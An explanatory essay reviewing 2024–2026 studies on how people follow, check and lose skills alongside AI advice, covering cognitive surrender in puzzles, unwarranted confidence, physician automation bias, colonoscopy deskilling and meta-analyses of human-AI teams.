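A model differs most clearly from a human adviser in how many people share it. Consultants follow fashions too, but a hundred of them have had different careers and clients, while a hundred conversations with one model can produce nearly the same idea. A colleague with biased opinions influences one office, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that large numbers of people using the same biased model could move a whole population's position on a policy.

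Models differ from human colleagues in fluency, but only by degree. A colleague's list is often uneven, with a careful paragraph on the two options they have worked on and a few words on the rest, so the manager can partly judge how much thought went into each. A model can write an equally confident sentence for all ten. Readers also tend to credit the model with expertise. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only 15% of participants whose view the assistant opposed said it lacked knowledge.

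The manager also has no record of the options the model left out. A search engine has a second page of results, and a consultant can usually explain which plans they rejected and why. If the manager asks the model what it left out, it will write more options. These may be useful, but they come from the same model as the first ten. The drivers are a better check, especially if the manager asks for their ideas before showing them the list.

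## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

A model's list can contain errors as well as gaps. The parcel manager might read that a depot would save each van 40 minutes a day when the true figure is 15. The manager can reject that option, but has little reason to unless they spot the error or at least realise they can't judge the claim. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well people do this by giving them an AI assistant that was often wrong.

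*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

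In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could choose to consult a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants always entered the final answer themselves.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more puzzles where the chatbot was wrong weren't noticeably less confident.

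### How much of this is surrender?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the whole. They classified participants as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the puzzle. But they inferred how people thought from the answers they gave. A participant who thought hard but made the usual mistake counts as surrendering, while one who copied a right answer without reading the explanation isn't counted at all.

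The faulty chatbot also gave the wrong answer that people tend to give on their own. People working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. When people consulted it, they were right at most 20% of the time. If they were about as able as everyone else, the chatbot changed at least 26 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. That loss is large, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 80% figure.

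People noticed some of the errors, since they rejected 20% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. But most errors seem to have gone unnoticed. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less affected.

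### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which Shaw and Nave picked at random as a comparison. About half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time with or without the limit. But hurried participants followed fewer of its right answers, 67% instead of 80%, and were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. This change in how selective they were could itself be due to chance. About a third of all participants used the chatbot once or never, and they performed much like people who didn't have it.

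In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

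The same participants got both pay and feedback, so this experiment can't show which one made the difference. Later studies tested them separately.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in text on the internet, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

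In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, while in the others people had to ask for it.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
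| 1b (stored answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, accuracy across experiments 2 to 4 fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Only the second experiment measured confidence. With AI, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when it was. Without AI or money, people's confidence was close to the 28% of questions they got right, but with AI they got only 10% right despite being far more confident.

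When money was at stake, people consulted the AI less (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3, in the third experiment), and those who had access to it answered more accurately. But the money did little to restore their willingness to decline to answer. Under that experiment's payment rule, the results work out to an average loss of about 3 cents for people without AI and 36 cents for people with it.

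Whether this was sensible delegation depends on what participants knew. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody had told participants that the questions would mislead the model, and the procedure gave them no feedback. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above one half, so someone who expected the AI to know most facts about films had good reason to answer, even with money at stake.

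The drop in right answers is also partly a drop in lucky guesses, because the marking was generous. The researchers accepted "a car" as the answer to which vehicle a character drives, although it was a blue Toyota. They accepted green, brown or blue for the colour of a cartoon turtle. Newer models would also mislead people less often. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the question about the car but often got the others right.

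The experiments are still strong evidence that people can't tell when a model has gone beyond what it can answer reliably, and that a fluent answer can keep them from noticing their own ignorance. A manager who knows nothing about depots would normally realize this and ask someone, but may see no need to after reading a confident paragraph about them.

### How often the model must be right

An unreliable assistant can still improve people's answers overall. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to it do better on average than people working alone if

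71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8.

This simplifies to 39.5p > 14.3, so p must be above 36%. (The rounded figures in the paper's abstract, a gain of 25 points from a correct AI and a loss of 15 from a faulty one, give 15/40, or 37.5%.) The same calculation for the third experiment gives different results with and without pay and feedback.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | With AI set to be right | With AI set to be wrong | Break-even |
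|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The chatbot could help people even when it was right less often than they were. Participants' own accuracy in the first experiment was 45.8%, so someone who consulted the chatbot at random and always followed it would break even if it was equally accurate. Participants broke even when it was right only 36% of the time, because they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and perhaps also because they consulted it on the puzzles they found hardest. With pay and feedback, people solved more puzzles on their own, so the chatbot had to be more accurate to be worth consulting.

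Access to the chatbot helped people in the experiments even though it was wrong about half the time. In the second experiment, people without a time limit solved 51.9% of puzzles with the chatbot and 46.9% without it. Only the group with pay and feedback gained nothing, solving 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system may be the best policy.

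The break-even point depends on the assumptions that people would treat a chatbot the same way if its error rate were different, and that every mistake is equally serious. The second assumption is true of puzzles but not of decisions about depots. A company that signs a ten-year lease because of one wrong figure may lose more than it gains from many small improvements.

### When the person is there to catch errors

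Many organisations keep a person in the process to catch the model's mistakes, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer decides before seeing the model's answer, and the two make their mistakes independently, the reviewer will be right in 8 of the 10 cases the model gets wrong. Comparing their answers will reveal those 8 errors, along with about 18 false alarms that somebody has to sort out. If the reviewer sees the model's answer first and, like the people in the puzzle experiment, rejects only a fifth of its wrong answers, they will catch just 2 of the 10 errors.

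The reviewer in the second case may be acting sensibly, since someone who is right 80% of the time has reason to give some deference to a model that is right 90% of the time. But the organisation then has only the model's judgement, signed off by the reviewer, when it believes it has two judgements. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where hospitals may treat a language model as a second reader for the doctor. A second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people already found tempting, so their puzzles were a hard test of human checking. An invented statistic about van journeys might be easier to catch, or harder if the manager has no figures of their own.

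### Can people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that come closest to an independent replication. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first three experiments, the assistant ran on GPT-4.5 and argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, and the fifth tested whether students still believed it. The instructions warned that the assistant might not always be correct and told students to think critically.

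The third and most demanding experiment had 420 students. In the final conversation, the assistant always argued against a right answer, one that students had been 95% confident in on average. Only some students had learned after each conversation whether their answer was right. For comparison, some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

| Gave up their right answer | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
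|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance). An earlier experiment, whose last question was one students were unsure about, gave the same result, at 90% and 89%. So feedback can make people more careful even when nobody pays them for right answers. In the experiments on film questions, money alone had a smaller effect.

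But feedback also has a downside when the assistant is usually right. Students who had just seen it proved right four times gave up a right answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had received no feedback. They had learned to trust the assistant and had no warning that its fifth answer was different. This problem matters more for current models than that of an assistant that is always wrong. A manager who has checked a model's figures twenty times and found them correct has a good reason to stop checking, and will then miss the error in the twenty-first.

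Knowledge helps people notice errors to some extent. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it sometimes disagreed with students on questions they felt confident about. It persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On questions where students had little confidence, it was no more persuasive when it was right. Jones and colleagues also found that, even without feedback, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, yet followed both equally in the end.

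### Doctors and lawyers

Professionals know their field better than students know physics puzzles, so they should catch more errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. But physicians who had the right answer gave it up 35% of the time when the model disagreed, which is still better than most participants in the puzzle experiments did.

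Physicians resisted 92% of the model's wrong advice when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% when it came with one. They also adopted right advice more often when it had a citation (77% versus 34%), so they were treating citations as a sign of quality. Advice with and without citations may have concerned different kinds of questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from missing a model's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and around 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate clinical errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the other, with errors in three of the six cases. The trial took place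 in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Experience partly protects people from following a model's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. It also notes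 that the studies it found had not directly tested whether the fluent language of generative models makes people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite earlier work in which experienced radiologists ignored correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In their own experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves expert accepted less of an AI's advice over time, even though the advice was always appropriate and they never learned who had been right. So experience may lead people to reject more advice, good and bad alike, which is different from recognising bad advice.

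Evidence from everyday work is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A program could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test what doctors do with wrong advice.

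The best-known failures involve lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes how US courts penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. Many of the lawyers said they hadn't known this could happen, or had thought the tool was something like a curated legal database. They could have caught the errors by looking up each case, which takes a few minutes. These episodes can't show how common the failure is, because courts don't hear about the invented cases that lawyers find and delete before filing.

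## Does relying on a model weaken people's own judgement over time?

Most of the doctors and lawyers in those studies presumably learned their trade without AI. People who spend years reviewing a model's proposals may lose those skills, because judgement depends on practice and reviewing provides less of it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Without practice, an experienced operator can gradually become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill.

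Bainbridge thought that thinking skills also need practice. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback. Someone who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which the next generation of operators would not have.

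A parcel manager who draws up a plan has to work out why a depot might be better than a night shift, and learns months later whether that was right. A manager who picks from a model's list still gets the feedback but does less of the thinking. If the ability to plan fades as a result (deskilling), the manager loses some real authority, because someone who can no longer produce a workable plan has a worse fallback when all the model's options are poor.

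But people can also do worse without AI because they never learned the skill, or because they have got used to quick answers and give up sooner. Most experiments so far are about these two problems.

### After a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States and analyses data from 1,058 of them. Two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. One group worked through 5 to 12 problems with access to a GPT-5-based chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and participants did three more problems alone. The other group had no AI at any point. Each session took about 15 minutes or less.

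| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those who could copy the chatbot's answers, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

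How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without AI, although both had worked unaided. All the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems.

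These experiments don't show that anyone lost a skill. The people without AI had just practised on several similar problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers, so the AI group may have learned less. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Participants earned the same whether they solved a problem, got it wrong or skipped it, so they had less reason to keep trying than a manager whose bonus depends on delivery times.

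Studies with longer periods of practice found similar results for people learning something new. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice, but 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm. It also cites a separate randomised study in which programmers with AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar code library. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help with logic puzzles when each request cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Here too, people chose whether to ask, so the help itself may not have caused the difference.

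### Finding an answer and choosing one

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on 1,100 people, using tasks closer to choosing a plan than solving fractions is. In one experiment people came up with ideas, and in the other they narrowed ideas down. In each, some people worked alone, some saw answers from GPT-4o and some got coaching from it. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute before doing the last part unaided.

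In the first experiment, 460 people came up with creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a bottle. Those who had seen the model's ideas were later about as original as those who had always worked alone. Those who had received general strategies for coming up with ideas were less original than this group, and their ideas were more alike.

Kumar and colleagues designed the second experiment, with 640 people, to test how people refine and select ideas. Participants saw three words and had one minute to find a fourth that goes with all of them, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". They did three puzzles with or without help, then two alone. On those two, people who had received the answers earlier did about as well as those who had worked alone throughout. The coached group, which had received lists of related words instead, scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had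 worked alone (plausible range 2.7 to 18.6). The analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as independent, which would make this result look more certain than it is.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the people who asked for answers did worst. One possible reason for the difference is that people learn a method from a set of fraction problems but very little from three short word puzzles, so those given the puzzle answers missed hardly any useful practice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coaching gave people too much to take in and disrupted the moment of insight that such puzzles require.

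These puzzles are also a poor test of how well people choose between options. Each has one right answer, and anyone who thinks of "book" can see at once that it fits. The parcel manager has ten plausible answers and no quick way to tell which is right.

Board games are a better test, because a player has to pick one of several legal moves. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, compared 111 people who had help from GPT-5.5, which was given the best move each time, in the last part of a game of Othello with 100 who played without it. The assisted group finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, and the others with 21.5. In two later games that everyone played unaided, the assisted group was ahead by only 0.25 discs, which could easily be chance. Help with choosing moves had done no detectable harm, but it had taught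 people little. Even so, the assisted group rated their success in the unaided games about a third of a standard deviation higher than the others did.

Some of the Othello players did seem to benefit. Those who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages to the model later averaged 1.8 discs more per unaided game than people who had never had AI help. Players who often asked for the next move tended to do better while they had the model and worse afterwards. But Li and colleagues let players choose how to talk to the model, and people who like to reason about a position may learn more from any game.

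*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested judgement over a longer period, asking people to judge whether news items were true over four weeks. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Their accuracy before each session with the AI did not change significantly over the four weeks, so they showed no lasting gain or loss of skill. However, their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mainly because they missed more fake ones. This looks more like a temporary drop in vigilance than a loss of ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that the study had no comparison group without AI over the same weeks, so something else may have caused the fall.

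### Doctors with decades of experience

There is little evidence that people lose skills they already have, and most of it comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in this study was a program that marks possible growths on the screen, not a generative model.

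Four Polish clinics introduced the program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

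This was an observational study, so other changes at the clinics could explain the drop. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could have given doctors less time or made them more tired. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest drops were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

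The results with AI give another reason for doubt. After the program arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived (though this difference could be chance). Randomised trials had suggested that such programs raise the rate by about eight percentage points. If the clinics had become busier or their patients healthier, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

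The harm to patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed almost the same. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

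The parcel manager can also lose some skills without much harm, such as calculating a delivery route by hand, which software does reliably. But a manager who no longer has a feel for how long deliveries take can't tell whether a depot would save each van 40 minutes a day.

### A trial that found no lasting change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

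| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find more growths while they had it. Their detection rate also looks higher after they stopped using AI than before they started, but the three who had found the fewest growths at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed. Their results make a drop as large as the Polish study's main estimate unlikely, but don't rule out a smaller one. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

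Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Detection without AI may therefore suffer only while people use AI regularly, and recover once they stop. If so, doctors could regain their skills, but patients examined without AI would still be worse off, because hospitals that adopt AI usually intend to keep using it. A manager who consults a model most days and occasionally has to decide without one would have the same problem.

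### What workers say about their own thinking

Few people who use generative AI at work take a test without it, so some researchers ask them about their thinking instead. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers. The workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Those more confident in the AI also reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more.

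Such answers can show which parts of a job people believe they have handed over, but not whether their judgement has weakened, because a worker who puts in less effort with AI may be as capable as ever without it. They also don't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, since people may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought. And people can be wrong about their own performance, as the Othello players were when they rated their unaided games.

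### Has AI use made anyone better at working alone?

Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, looked for lasting effects of using ChatGPT, good or bad. They randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight sessions of riddles, reading exercises and similar tasks over four weeks, with or without ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT was faster or more accurate on several tasks. Everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI before and after the four weeks, and the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts.

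This is weak evidence that using AI is harmless. With 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those Liu and colleagues found. The test also measured broad abilities such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic, which few people would expect to fade after at most eight hours with a chatbot. The study does suggest that working faster with AI doesn't mean a person's ability has improved.

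Evidence of lasting improvement is also weak. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors also gain experience over three years, so AI may not explain the improvement. The other promising case is the Othello players who reasoned aloud, but they may have been unusual to begin with.

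### What nobody has measured

There are no long follow-ups with a proper comparison group. The experiments on fractions, word puzzles and board games tested people within minutes, and the longest randomised study here lasted a few weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and what students learned. But it was not an experiment, and it infers this from differences in how easily AI could do each problem and how closely students were supervised. It also concerns students who are still learning, not adults who might forget what they know.

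Studies also rarely measure people's ability to choose separately from their ability to do the work. A manager might lose the ability to write a plan but still choose well between plans, just as an editor who seldom writes can recognise a good article. Or the manager might still be able to write a plan but have stopped asking whether speed matters more than cost. A test on fractions would not detect either change.

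An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning managers to spend a year choosing either from a model's lists or from lists they had drawn up with colleagues. Some weeks after the year ended, both groups would work without AI on the same set of past business decisions, whose results the researchers already knew. They would pick an option, say what was missing from the list and explain how they had weighed speed against cost. Managers would need to see how their own choices turned out within the year, because without that feedback neither group would have much chance to improve.

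## What does it cost in accuracy to leave the last word to a human?

To find out how much accuracy is lost when a person can overrule a model that is better at the task, researchers have to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The table breaks down the overall result mentioned earlier.

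| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

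People chose from a fixed set of answers in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The last row of the table therefore comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost by leaving that decision to a human. Where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, adding a human decider lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. The recruiters who scored ten points below their own AI also lost accuracy this way.

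One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. Under the same assumption, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of such cases with the birds, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are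 also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than a coin toss on their own, so they had little basis for judging whether the AI was right.

### Newer studies of generative models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, plausible range −0.52 to −0.18). This range overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown. The agents could have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. In medicine, *Human–large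 language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

These averages may overstate the loss in accuracy for people who have time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most never told participants whether they had been right. The human–AI pair tended to do better in the studies that did. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback caused the improvement, but it is consistent with the experiment in which students without feedback followed good and bad assistants equally often.

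Talking to a model may also make people more accurate. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then while talking to a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above GPT-4o's own score. Even a model that scored only 39% alone raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

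People also gained on questions that the model could not solve by itself. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which the AI gave a fixed recommendation with an explanation, people did worse than they did without help on every question the AI got wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a person in a conversation can rephrase a question or supply a missing step, so the model performs better than it did when researchers tested it alone.

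### Letting the machine decide when it is confident

An organisation can use selective automation, in which the machine decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used a fact-checking experiment to work out how confident the machine should be before it decides a case alone. Participants saw a statement based on Wikipedia, along with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of a further prize.

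From the answers of 1,501 people, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a function V(x), the probability that a person who sees the estimate x classifies the statement correctly. Anyone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The machine should therefore decide whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

The rule doesn't depend on why people make mistakes, since laziness, bias and ignorance all affect V.

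| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

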